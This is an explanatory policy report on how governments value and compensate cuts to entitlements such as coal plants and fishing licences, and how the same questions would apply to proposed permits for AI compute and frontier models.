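Shareholders who expected payment were right, since the Commission approved it in 2016. The price was close to €600,000 a megawatt, about nine times the average in the first hard-coal auction. The two figures are not fully comparable, because lignite plants were cheaper to run and their owners had to keep them ready for emergencies. Even so, an owner who saw the 2015 payment had reason to expect another. Sen and von Schickfus describe such expectations as almost self-fulfilling, because a government may pay to avoid a sudden collapse in the value of large energy companies.

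### What coal phase-outs have promised

Compensation has been common where governments have had a lot of coal power to close. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found 43 countries with dated pledges to end coal power and 24 with compensation policies. Every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge planned to compensate someone. They estimate total compensation at $209 billion, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion.

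Some of these plans are far from firm. The total includes $107 billion from rich countries for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, but donors had committed only $25 billion of that. The researchers reached $107 billion by assuming that support for Indonesia and Vietnam would continue beyond the first few years, until those countries had closed their coal plants.

To compare countries, Nacke and colleagues divided the promised compensation by the carbon dioxide that early closure would avoid. The average was $37.50 a ton, which is within the range of recent European carbon prices. They take this to suggest that compensation is a rational policy, because a society can pay about the same to emit the carbon or to avoid it. But the state has to fund compensation, whereas it earns money when power companies buy carbon allowances at auction. The average also doesn't show that governments had to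 pay this much, and some critics think Germany paid coal companies more than their plants were worth.

Coal mines may help explain why RWE did so much better in Germany. Nacke and colleagues put Germany's planned compensation at $66 billion, including money for regions and workers, and the Netherlands' at about $200 million. Countries without active coal mining, such as the Netherlands, Italy and France, tended to promise less for each ton avoided. A lignite plant usually stands beside the mine that supplies it, so closing the plant also puts miners out of work and can damage a whole district. Dutch plants could burn imported coal, so closing them put no Dutch miners out of work.

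Owners and workers do not share the money equally. Leaving aside the funds for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, governments planned about $66 billion for coal regions, $23 billion for mining and power companies, and only about $6 billion, in four countries, for unemployment benefits and retraining. Some of the regional money may reach workers, for example through retraining for miners, but it may also go to roads or new businesses that hire other people.

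## How is the loss valued, and what can replace a cash payment?

Whether Germany overpaid its coal companies depends on what their plants were worth, and valuers often disagree even about ordinary land. Vieira and colleagues cite a study of 94 Dutch appeals over compulsory purchases, in which the final compensation was on average 57% above the buyer's last offer. Fishing licences and power plants are harder to value than land because fewer change hands. A government can avoid some of these disputes by giving holders time instead of money, or by writing the terms of a future cut into the entitlement when issuing it.

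### Four ways to value a loss

Suppose a government cancels the licence of a fisher who lands $100,000 of fish a year. After paying for fuel, bait, repairs and his own labour, and setting money aside to replace his boat, he has $20,000 left. He bought the boat and gear five years ago for $150,000, expected them to last 15 years, and could sell them now for $60,000. A similar licence recently sold for $120,000.

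| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Price of a recent sale × licences lost | $120,000 |
| Discounted profit at 5.5% | $20,000 ÷ 0.055 − $60,000 | $304,000 |
| Discounted profit at 16% | $20,000 ÷ 0.16 − $60,000 | $65,000 |
| Twice annual revenue | 2 × $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Three times annual revenue | 3 × $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Unrecovered cost of the boat | $150,000 × 10/15 − $60,000 | $40,000 |

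Using the market price takes the least calculation but depends on recent sales of similar entitlements. Where sales are rare, one deal can set the price for everyone, which gives holders a reason to arrange a sale at a high price. A government can also lower the price by announcing its plans before it values the entitlements. Prawn fishers near a gas project in Western Australia, for example, said the market value of their licences had "dissolved" after the announcement. The state's law on compulsory schemes therefore uses the market value on the day before the government publishes its proposal.

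To use discounted profit, a valuer forecasts each year's profit, divides it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years away, and adds the results. If profit stays constant forever, the total is annual profit divided by *r*. The valuer then subtracts what the boat would sell for, because the fisher keeps it. This method needs forecasts of catches, prices and costs, and each side can choose the assumptions that suit it. The two discount rates in the table come from a real dispute over abalone quota near a new marina in Perth.

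The divers' valuer began at A$1,853 a unit, based on 30 years of future earnings. The government offered A$308, three times the dockside value of a unit's yearly catch (3.68 kg at A$27.86 a kilogram). The divers came down to A$1,384, using a discount rate of 5.5%. Officials accepted their price and discount rate but counted only 10 years of earnings, which reduced the figure to A$754. The government then hired the accountants KPMG, who used a discount rate of 16%. The divers' representative sold most of his own units for A$1,400 each, partly to show what they were worth. After almost two years, the government paid A$1,115 a unit.

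When most of a fishing business's value is in its boat and gear, a small error in valuing the business causes a large error in valuing its licence. In South Australia, consultants estimated that an average net-fishing business was worth at most A$188,000. They subtracted A$140,000 for the boat and gear, which left A$48,000 for the licence. A 10% higher estimate for the business would have raised the licence's value by 39%. Licence holders valued the licence at A$150,000 to A$211,000, and the consultants warned that offers based on discounted profit would persuade few of them to sell.

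Officials can calculate compensation as a multiple of revenue using only catch records and dockside prices. This method ignores costs, so a fisher who makes a $40,000 profit on sales of $100,000 receives the same as one who breaks even on the same sales. The multiplier can also be arbitrary. In one Western Australian estuary, the government raised it from two to three after fishers objected to the first offers, and four of them then sold. If the formula includes years that have not ended, fishers can increase their payment by catching more.

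Western Australian fishers had a reason to under-report the value of their catch, because the state charged them a fee of 5.75% of it. A fisher who hid $10,000 of sales a year saved $575 in annual fees, but would lose $30,000 in compensation if it were set at three times annual sales. Vieira and his colleagues say under-reporting is one reason official dockside prices were too low.

Unrecovered cost is the purchase price multiplied by the fraction of the asset's life that remains, minus its resale value. Calculating it requires invoices, an expected lifespan and an estimate of the resale price. An owner can inflate the claim by exaggerating the lifespan. If the fisher said his boat would last 25 years instead of 15, his claim would rise from $40,000 to $60,000. The method also compensates owners for boats that would never have earned back their cost.

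Unrecovered cost can also include the price of the licence. If the fisher had paid $90,000 for his, he could claim $130,000 for the boat and licence together, while a neighbour who received a licence free could claim only for his boat. Counting the licence price fits Tullock's concern for second-hand buyers. But the committee that assessed claims over the gas project decided that the price prawn fishers had paid for their licences was irrelevant.

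Governments sometimes combine several valuation methods. When Victoria ended net fishing in the Gippsland Lakes, it paid each fisher A$371,000 for the licence, A$60,000 for equipment, and three times the average annual value of the catch. A fisher whose catch averaged A$100,000 a year received A$731,000. This counts some income twice, because the price of a licence already reflects the income it will bring.

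There is a case for paying more than the market price, however. A holder who has not sold at that price probably values the licence more highly, perhaps because he enjoys fishing or has no other trade. Victoria's general formula for cancelled licences includes an extra payment of up to 10% for this, and Swedish law adds 25% when the state compulsorily buys property.

### Lost income or lost market value?

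When a government closes part of a fishing ground, Vieira and his colleagues favour compensating fishers for lost income rather than for the fall in the market value of their licences. Licence prices do not reflect differences between fishers, and a valuer would have to separate the closure's effect on those prices from the effects of changes in fish prices, fuel costs and stock size.

Australia's national parks agency based compensation on lost income when it created new marine parks in 2018. It estimated each fisher's annual profit from the closed areas as 30% of the value of the catch taken there, and paid five years of that profit. If our fisher had caught $40,000 of his fish there each year, he would receive $60,000. If the closure reduced the price of every licence by 5%, a payment based on market value would give him only $6,000. The agency had first proposed 25% and four years, but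 it raised both figures after consultation, which increased payments by half.

The formula assumes that fishers cannot replace the lost catch elsewhere, which is often untrue. Western Australia's guidance reduces payments for mobile fish such as mackerel, which boats can still catch outside a closed area, but not for abalone, which stay on the reef. Officials could instead assess each business separately, as they did for many after closures at the Great Barrier Reef. Those payments averaged A$374,000, but the process was slow. Many owners needed money quickly, so they took a simpler payment, averaging A$25,000, and later regretted it.

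The argument for compensating lost income is weaker when a regulator cuts everyone's tradeable share by the same percentage, because the payment would ignore any rise in the price of quota. Vieira and his colleagues would not normally pay anyone for a routine adjustment to the catch limit.

### How a reverse auction works

A reverse auction lets holders name their own price, so officials do not have to estimate each holder's profits. It usually has five steps:

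1. The buyer announces how many licences it wants or how much it will spend, who may bid, and often a maximum price.
2. Each holder submits a sealed bid stating the payment they would accept.
3. The buyer ranks the bids from lowest to highest, either per licence or per tonne of recent catch.
4. The buyer accepts bids in that order until it reaches its target, its budget or its maximum price.
5. The buyer pays the winners and cancels their licences.

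Ranking offers by price per licence can waste money, because the cheapest licences often belong to people who hardly fish. A $20,000 licence used to land one tonne a year costs more per tonne than a $60,000 licence used to land ten.

Suppose a state wants to buy three licences from six crabbers, who would accept $20,000, $30,000, $45,000, $60,000, $90,000 and $150,000. If everyone bid honestly and the state paid each winner's bid, it would spend $95,000. But the crabber who would accept $20,000 has no reason to bid that little. If he expects the fourth-lowest bid to be about $60,000, he might ask for $55,000.

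The state could instead pay every winner the lowest rejected bid, $60,000, for a total of $180,000. A crabber with one licence then has no reason to exaggerate, because his bid does not set his payment and he would lose the sale if he asked for more than $60,000. A company with several licences might still bid high on one to raise the price of the others.

The auction works badly with few bidders. If only the three crabbers willing to sell for the least take part, and they know it, each can ask for the state's maximum price and still win. The state can restore some competition by announcing that it will always reject a third of the bids. It would then buy two licences at $45,000 each and leave the third crabber in business.

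Another solution is to offer a fixed price. *Buybacks with costly participation* uses a model and data from three fishing-licence buybacks to compare auctions with fixed prices. Working out a bid takes effort, which can keep holders away, and those who do bid ask for more because they face less competition. As a result, an auction may be no cheaper than a fixed price. The paper proposes a compromise with two prices and a lottery. For example, a holder might choose between $60,000 for certain and a one-in-two chance of selling for $80,000, and someone eager to leave would take the $60,000.

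South Australia offered a fixed A$180,000 for each licence to fish with nets and lines and A$140,000 for each licence to fish with lines only. It bought 96 of 307 licences, just above its 30% target. But it bought only 7 of the 54 net licences, so the higher price may have been too low for most of their owners.

An auction can attract many bids and still end without a sale. Maryland rejected all 494 bids in its first auction for crabbing licences, according to the trade site Fiskerforum. One crabber had asked for $425 million. The Knowledge Problem blog post *Crabs and Crabbers* contrasts this with an auction in which a state told farmers after each round which offers it would have accepted. The farmers could then revise their offers, and the final prices surprised few of them.

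A maximum price, which Germany's coal tenders also used, protects the buyer from absurdly high bids, but it needs to be high enough to attract sellers. In *Testbed Experiments for Improving the Cost-Effectiveness*, Cramton found that a cap that was too tight drove bidders out of experimental conservation auctions. A much looser cap did not reduce participation, though sellers made larger profits. He concluded that loosening a cap was generally less costly than tightening it.

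An auction can remove a lot of fishing capacity when enough owners want to leave. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) studied a $46 million auction on the US Pacific coast that retired over a third of the groundfish fleet's capacity. They found that the remaining boats benefited in ports where capacity fell relatively more.

The price in a voluntary auction is a poor guide to what a compulsory cut would cost. If the state cancelled all six crabbing licences and paid $60,000 for each, the crabbers who wanted $90,000 and $150,000 would be worse off. They had stayed out of the first sale because their licences were worth more to them than that.

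### What notice is worth

A government that announces a cut in advance lets owners keep earning until it takes effect. Let *π* be an asset's current annual profit, *d* the rate at which that profit declines, and *r* the discount rate. If the regulator ends the activity immediately, and the owner would have reinvested nothing, the owner loses

*L(0) = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of π e^(−(r+d)t) dt = π / (r + d)*

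With *T* years' notice, the owner loses only the profit after year *T*:

*L(T) = ∫ from T to ∞ of π e^(−(r+d)t) dt = e^(−(r+d)T) × π / (r + d)*

Dividing the second loss by the first gives *e^(−(r+d)T)*, the fraction of the immediate loss that remains after notice. For a power plant whose profit declines by 3% a year, at a discount rate of 7%, two years' notice leaves *e^(−0.2)*, or 82%, of the loss. Halving the loss would take almost seven years of notice.

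| Asset, at a 7% discount rate | 2 years' notice | 5 years' notice | 10 years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent entitlement, steady profit | 87% | 70% | 50% |
| Power plant, profit falling 3% a year | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| Equipment, profit falling 30% a year | 48% | 16% | 2% |

Advance notice therefore protects the owner of fast-ageing equipment, such as AI chips, much better than the owner of a permanent quota. It also helps more when an asset has a fixed closing date. If the power plant would have shut in ten years anyway, its owner still bears 71% of the loss after two years' notice, compared with 82% if it had no closing date.

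The formula assumes that profits during the notice period are the same as they would have been without the cut. An owner may earn more than this by cutting maintenance that would only have helped later. A fishing fleet may earn less if every boat rushes to catch what it can before the deadline. Notice also gives workers time to look for other jobs and keeps people from buying equipment they would soon have to abandon. The owner's loss doesn't include either benefit.

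Giving notice costs the treasury nothing, but the harm that prompted the cut continues during the notice period. Suppose the power plant earns $10 million in its first year and causes $15 million of harm every year. Immediate closure would cost its owner $100 million. Two years' notice would reduce that loss by $18 million, but the public would suffer harm worth $28 million in today's money. Closing the plant immediately and paying the owner $18 million would leave the owner just as well off and cost the public less. Even if raising and distributing the money added a quarter to the bill, the public would pay about $23 million.

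This holds whenever the yearly harm exceeds the yearly profit by enough to cover the cost of making the payment. A government may still prefer notice because it has no money, because replacement power takes time to build, or to avoid a long argument over how much to pay.

Victoria offered the Gippsland fishers full payment if they left in April 2020, or 20% less if they waited until after April 2021. For a fisher with annual sales of A$100,000, waiting would have reduced the payment by about A$146,000, more than the value of another year's catch. All ten remaining fishers left by April 2020.

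### Setting the terms in advance

A regulator can also limit future claims by issuing entitlements that expire. If each lasts ten years and a tenth expire every year, the regulator can cut the total by 10% in a year without cancelling any of them early. Holders know the expiry date and can plan their investments around it. But a holder with three years left will not pay $50,000 for equipment that earns $10,000 a year unless they expect to renew or can sell the equipment to the next holder.

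American radio licences show how hard it is to choose a good term. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang write that these licences have traditionally lasted 10 or 15 years to encourage companies to build networks, but that such long terms make it difficult to move frequencies to more valuable uses. They also argue that long, renewable television licences delayed valuable changes at huge cost. Their paper *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* discusses a proposal for three-year licences, which industry groups had criticised as too short for companies to recover some investments.

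Share entitlements have no such deadline, and nobody has to value the loss when the regulator lowers the cap. Buyers should pay less for a share than for a fixed quantity with guaranteed compensation, so a state that auctions shares in effect compensates them in advance through the lower price. Australia's water entitlements fall between the two, because governments bear part of some cuts.

A call option lets the regulator buy back an entitlement at a stated price. For example, an entitlement might be worth either $80 or $160 in five years, with equal probability. Ignoring interest and any income before then, a buyer would pay $120 for it. If the regulator can buy it back for $110, and the buyer expects it to do so if the entitlement is worth $160, the buyer would pay $95. The buyer gets a $25 discount now in exchange for accepting $110 later if the value is high.

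Like any fixed payment for quota, this does not encourage overinvestment. It also protects taxpayers from the price increase that their own purchases would cause, which was 60% in the earlier example with steep demand. The regulator could treat holders equally by buying back a fifth of each holder's units, and each holder would still benefit from the higher price of the units they keep.

If the stated price is too low, holders may fear that the regulator will take their entitlements cheaply, but if it is too high, the regulator may be unable to afford a necessary cut. The contract should also require the regulator to retire whatever it buys. Otherwise, it could repurchase entitlements for $110 and resell them for $160. Holders who received their entitlements free would get no discount, but the regulator's option to buy them back would reduce the value of what they were given.

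### Depreciating licences

Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, propose a licence that encourages its holder to invest but makes it easier for someone else to acquire. The holder regularly declares a price, pays the state a percentage of it as a fee, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Declaring a higher price makes a forced sale less likely but raises the fee. The licence depreciates in the sense that a 10% fee is equivalent to losing a tenth of the licence each period and buying it back at the declared price.

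*Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (2017) restates their model with one holder and one potential buyer. If the holder values the licence at *v*, declares a price *p*, faces a probability *q(p)* of a sale and pays a fee rate *τ*, the expected payoff is

*p × q(p) + v × (1 − q(p)) − τ × p*

The holder does best by declaring a price *p* that satisfies *p − v = (q − τ) / |q′|*, where *v* is what the licence is worth to them, *q* is the chance of a sale, *τ* is the fee rate, and *|q′|* is how quickly the chance of a sale falls as the price rises. The holder therefore declares more than the licence is worth to them when the chance of a sale is greater than the fee rate, and declares its true value when the two are equal.

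Suppose the holder values the licence at $100 and a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 and $150. With no fee, the holder declares a price of $125 and has a 25% chance of selling, although half of buyers value the licence more than the holder does. A 10% fee lowers the declared price to $120 and raises the chance of a sale to 30%. With a 50% fee, the holder declares $100 and would sell to any buyer who values the licence more than that.

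Such a high fee would discourage investment, since an owner who improves an asset must declare a higher price and pay a larger fee. At a discount rate of 5%, an improvement that earns $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000. With an annual fee of 10%, it is worth only $1,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or about $6,700. Weyl and Zhang argue that their licence balances investment and reallocation better than existing designs, though it achieves neither perfectly.

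The scheme is designed to move resources to better users, but a regulator could also use it to lower a cap. The regulator could buy entitlements at the declared prices, starting with the lowest, without hiring a valuer. Or it could refuse to sell back the tenth that each holder loses every year. Without repurchases, holders would have 59% of their original entitlement after five years and 35% after ten. Holders would have known when they bought the entitlement that the regulator could do this.

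The fee is hardest on owners whose equipment is useless without the licence. A fisher who would lose $50,000 on her boat if someone bought her quota has to declare a value $50,000 higher to protect herself, which adds $5,000 a year at a 10% fee. If she cannot afford that and declares less, a richer company can buy the quota without covering her full loss on the boat.

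## What would be cut if compute or frontier models were licensed?

If a government cut a company's compute permit, the company's loss would depend on what the permit covered and what else its AI chips could do. Similarly, a fisher whose boat is useless without quota loses more from a cut than one who can use the boat elsewhere. As of late 2026, no government had issued tradeable compute permits, but researchers had proposed several schemes, and governments had restricted chips and models in other ways.

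### Four things a regulator could cap

A regulator could limit the chips a company owns, the compute it uses to train models, the compute it uses to run them, or the models it may offer to the public. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference. Training and inference use similar specialised chips, and engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

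| What the regulator limits | What a 20% cut means | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | The company sells or switches off a fifth of its chips | Use the remaining chips for anything |
| Compute for training | The company does a fifth less training | Run existing models on the idle chips |
| Compute for running models | Users get a fifth fewer answers, unless the models become more efficient | Train new models on the idle chips |
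| Permission to offer a model | No equivalent, because the model stays on the market, leaves it or loses some of its uses | Run another model on the same chips |

The last column may understate how severe the middle two limits would be. One company can move its chips from training to answering questions without much loss, but if every developer did so at once, the price of answers would fall and the chips would earn less.

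A deployment licence is hard to cut by a percentage. Australia's risk-sharing rule can assign the first 3% of a water cut to irrigators, but a ban on one model can't be divided that way. A regulator could instead narrow the licence, for example by allowing hospitals but not the general public to use the model.

A regulator could also reduce what permits cover, without announcing a cut, by changing how it measures a chip's speed. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, rate an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about 134 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use 989 trillion for the same chip and precision. The larger figure counts circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on. If a regulator issued permits in FLOP using the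 smaller figure and later adopted the larger one, each permit would cover about a seventh as many hours of chip time.

### Permits for training

Christoph's 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on compute for "high-stakes" training. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, limit their total compute in each period and issue tradeable permits. Auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

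The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, lower for those with strong safeguards. Suppose a developer has permits for 100 units of compute and a multiplier of 1. If evaluators raise its multiplier to 1.25, the same permits cover only 80 units.

Raising every developer's multiplier to 1.25 would have the same effect as requiring factories to surrender 1.25 allowances for each tonne they emit. Raising it for only one developer would require that company to buy 25 more permits, while its rivals would need no more than before. The company could reverse the increase by improving its safeguards, which the multiplier is meant to encourage. Compensation would weaken that incentive, because the state would be paying the company for being judged more dangerous.

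Christoph acknowledges that regulators may set a cap too high. He cites the EU, which issued too many carbon permits at first and tightened the cap after prices crashed. He does not discuss whether permit holders should be compensated if the same happened with compute. The answer would depend partly on how long permits lasted. If they lasted one year, the regulator could sell fewer the next year without taking any from their owners, much as the EU withholds carbon allowances from auctions. Companies that had bought chips expecting to buy permits later would bear the loss.

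### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi propose annual allowances for the electricity used to run AI models for customers. They would not limit training, because they fear that doing so would damage research. Large AI companies would receive the allowances free and could sell or save any they did not need. The aim is to reward efficiency, which would reduce emissions and give small, efficient companies something to sell. Free allocation is meant to discourage companies from moving abroad.

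Each company's allocation would be

*A = O × B × C*

where *A* is its allowances, *O* is its output in FLOP, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and *C* is an "assistance factor", normally 1. A company that needs *E* units of power per FLOP can then perform *A/E* FLOP. In simplified units, a company with an output of 1,000 and a benchmark of 1 receives 1,000 allowances. If its own equipment needs only 0.8 of a unit per FLOP, it can do 1,250 units of work, or do 1,000 and sell 200 allowances.

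Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient. If it falls to 0.9, the company receives 900 allowances. A company whose equipment improves at the same rate can do as much work as before, while one with older chips must buy allowances or do less. The regulator could also lower a company's assistance factor because it used fossil fuels, broke the rules or acted as a monopolist. A factor of 0.8 would remove a fifth of its allowances. Bornstein and Bedi do not discuss paying holders for either kind of cut.

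The formula alone doesn't cap the total number of allowances. If the industry's output doubles while the benchmark falls by 10%, the regulator gives out 80% more allowances. The EU uses a similar formula for free carbon allowances, but scales down every company's allocation if the total would exceed a limit. Without such a step, the regulator would be setting an efficiency standard rather than a limit on the total. Companies would also have a reason to run more computation now, because recent output would determine their future allowances.

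Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that companies would use less compute under their scheme. A company chooses *x*, the amount of computation, and *y*, the amount it sells to others (negative if it buys), to maximise

*u = −1/x^k − a x + b y*, with *x + y ≤ F*

Here 1/*x*^*k* measures how badly its AI performs, *a* is the running cost per unit, *b* is the price of an allowance for one unit, and *F* is the amount its free allowances cover. The best choice is

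*x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))*

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of computation with no scheme and about 7.1 if allowances cost 0.01. The size of its free allocation, *F*, does not appear in the answer, so a larger allocation makes the company richer but doesn't change how much computation it uses, just as a fixed payment for quota gives a fisher no extra reason to build a ship.

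The model takes the allowance price as given, so estimating the effect of a cut requires a further step. Suppose all companies are identical and each receives allowances for 7.1 units, which makes the price 0.01. If the regulator reduces every allocation by 20%, the price rises to about 0.021, where companies want only as many allowances as they have. Each company's smaller allocation is then worth about 70% more than its original one. Demand for allowances in this model is inelastic at every price, so any cut raises the total value of the remaining allowances.

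The companies are still worse off, because they use all their allowances and their AI performs less well. A company that had also saved allowances for two or more units from earlier years would gain, because the rise in the saved allowances' value would outweigh its losses. These results follow from the curve that Bornstein and Bedi assume, and a market with real customers might behave differently.

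### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the scenario *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor to the project, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace about 98.5% of existing ones. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect.

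Existing companies would keep training and selling models there, under a limit on how capable a model could be. Both governments would raise this limit together, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans while researchers worked on safety. Governments would also limit how fast companies could add compute and robots. They would auction permits for this capacity and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds, according to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

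Because the plan allows for growth, a permit holder could lose money without any cut. If governments released capacity faster than a company had expected, a permit it bought at a high price in an early auction would lose value. Western Australia's lobster fishers feared a similar loss when the state planned to allow a larger catch and sell part of it. A company that had built a data centre to train a more capable model would lose money if governments held the ceiling for longer than planned, even though it kept all its chips and permits.

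Moving the chips to a licensed site would strand the building that housed them, its cooling system and its connection to the electricity grid. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two of the people who wrote the plan, mentions American data centres ending up in Mongolia. Astral Codex Ten describes how the two governments would find and inspect the chips, but not whether anyone would pay their owners for the move.

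The dividend would give everyone an interest in the cap. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast and the dividend, which is pegged to compute, grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a large fall in prices. If the dividend followed the amount of compute, a 20% cut would reduce everyone's income. If it followed auction revenue, a cut might raise incomes, just as the EU earned more from fewer carbon allowances in 2025.

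The case for such a dividend is that AI could concentrate income among the owners of machines. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the share of income going to compute and robots to grow once AI can do every essential job. They survey ways of sharing that income, including state-issued permits for compute and robots. If governments had to compensate permit holders for later cuts, some of the money raised for citizens would go back to the owners.

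### A treaty with limits on training

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, have drafted a much stricter treaty. It would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could train them further with at most 10^23 FLOP.

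These limits apply to each training run, with no total to divide among companies, so nobody would hold a tradeable share. They would still make a large data centre much less useful for training. At the speeds the authors assume, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10^24 limit, while 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours. The data centre's owner could keep the chips busy by running existing models. An owner that also had one of the best existing models might even gain, since nobody could legally train a better one.

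The treaty also covers chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored site. Large data centres could usually stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

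Later cuts could come with almost no notice. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the training limits or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. The paper already suggests that the cluster threshold might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8.

They also give a reason to expect repeated cuts under any limit measured in FLOP. Better methods have reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a regulator who wanted to hold ability constant would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. A developer could still train a model as capable as before, so it would have lost little compared with its starting position. But it would need only a ninth as many chips, and the owners of the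 rest would have to find another use for them. The treaty restricts research into better methods partly to prevent this.

None of its 15 articles requires governments to pay owners for their losses. In their commentary, however, the authors suggest that the United States might use its power to take private property for public purposes, which would require compensation. They add that governments would not need to own the chips, because private owners could keep them under supervision.

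In an appendix on finding chips, the authors suggest that governments might buy chips outright, or offer benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. Governments might also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them, so that nobody could repair and hide them. The authors rate such payments as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. They give no rating for clusters of 10,000 or more.

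The payments are therefore mainly a way to find chips. A university department could hide 50 chips in a basement, so it makes sense to pay it to declare them. The owner of a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city cannot hide it, so needs no such reward. Governments following this advice might pay the department and give the data centre's owner nothing, even if the owner lost far more.

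### Restrictions that governments have imposed

The closest any government has come to capping chips is the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule let close allies buy advanced chips with few limits, while countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a national limit for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s, although small orders did not count towards it.

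The limit applied to new exports, so owners abroad could keep the chips they had. No company held a tradeable share of a country's total. The likely losers were chip makers, which would have had fewer customers, and developers that had built data centres in countries such as India or Malaysia and still needed chips for them. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A company that had rushed to buy chips before the limit took effect would have spent money to avoid a shortage that did not happen.

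The EU has a power closer to revoking a deployment licence, although developers do not need a licence. Under the AI Act's timetable, from August 2026 the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act creates no right to compensation for the provider or for businesses that have built products on the model.

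A recall would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it could do little about a model whose files thousands of people had already downloaded. Scher and his colleagues do not think governments could stop people from using such models, so their treaty would limit further training of them.

Italy's data protection authority imposed a suspension in March 2023, using EU privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, refunded paying subscribers there, and restored the service after giving users more information and control over their data. The company bore the cost, but it kept its chips and its other markets, and it could end the suspension by changing how it operated.

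Companies also hold models back without being ordered to. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse, and it did not publish the full version until November. A company that delays its own release controls the timing and has nobody to claim compensation from. Voluntary delays would also complicate claims over a later ban, because a six-month ban costs a developer little if it would have withheld the model that long anyway, and only the developer knows what it had planned.

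China comes closest to licensing deployment. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer AI services to the public that can influence opinion. In practice, officials also review models before launch. These permissions cannot be traded, and their number is not capped. As of late 2026, no country has a binding cap on the compute used for AI with entitlements issued under it.

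## How much AI investment would a tighter cap strand?

How much investment a tighter cap on compute would strand depends first on what companies have bought and how fast it loses value. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of US output. They expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres that year. If a cap idled 30% of what the American companies bought in 2026 alone, the idle part would have cost them about $200 billion. That is close to the $209 billion that Nacke and colleagues estimated for compensation under coal phase-outs worldwide.

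The owners could lose much less than this, or more, depending on how long the equipment would have kept earning money, what else they can use it for, and how much warning they get.

### Chips and buildings

Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues model a site that runs for 12 years and replaces its chips every four, so each site uses three sets of chips. They acknowledge that the four-year life is controversial, and companies generally assume longer lives in their accounts. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years, Meta moved to five and a half, and Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five.

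Rental prices are better evidence than accounting lives of how fast chips lose value, because an accounting life is the owner's estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, a drop of about 27% if the later price was $2.20. New designs push down the price of old ones, and Nvidia now releases one every year. Its latest, Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

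Old chips may still last longer than this suggests. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 investor call, customers were fully using their older chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and a chip can be in full use even as the price customers pay for it falls. But an owner who still has customers for five-year-old chips loses more from a sudden cut than one who was about to scrap them.

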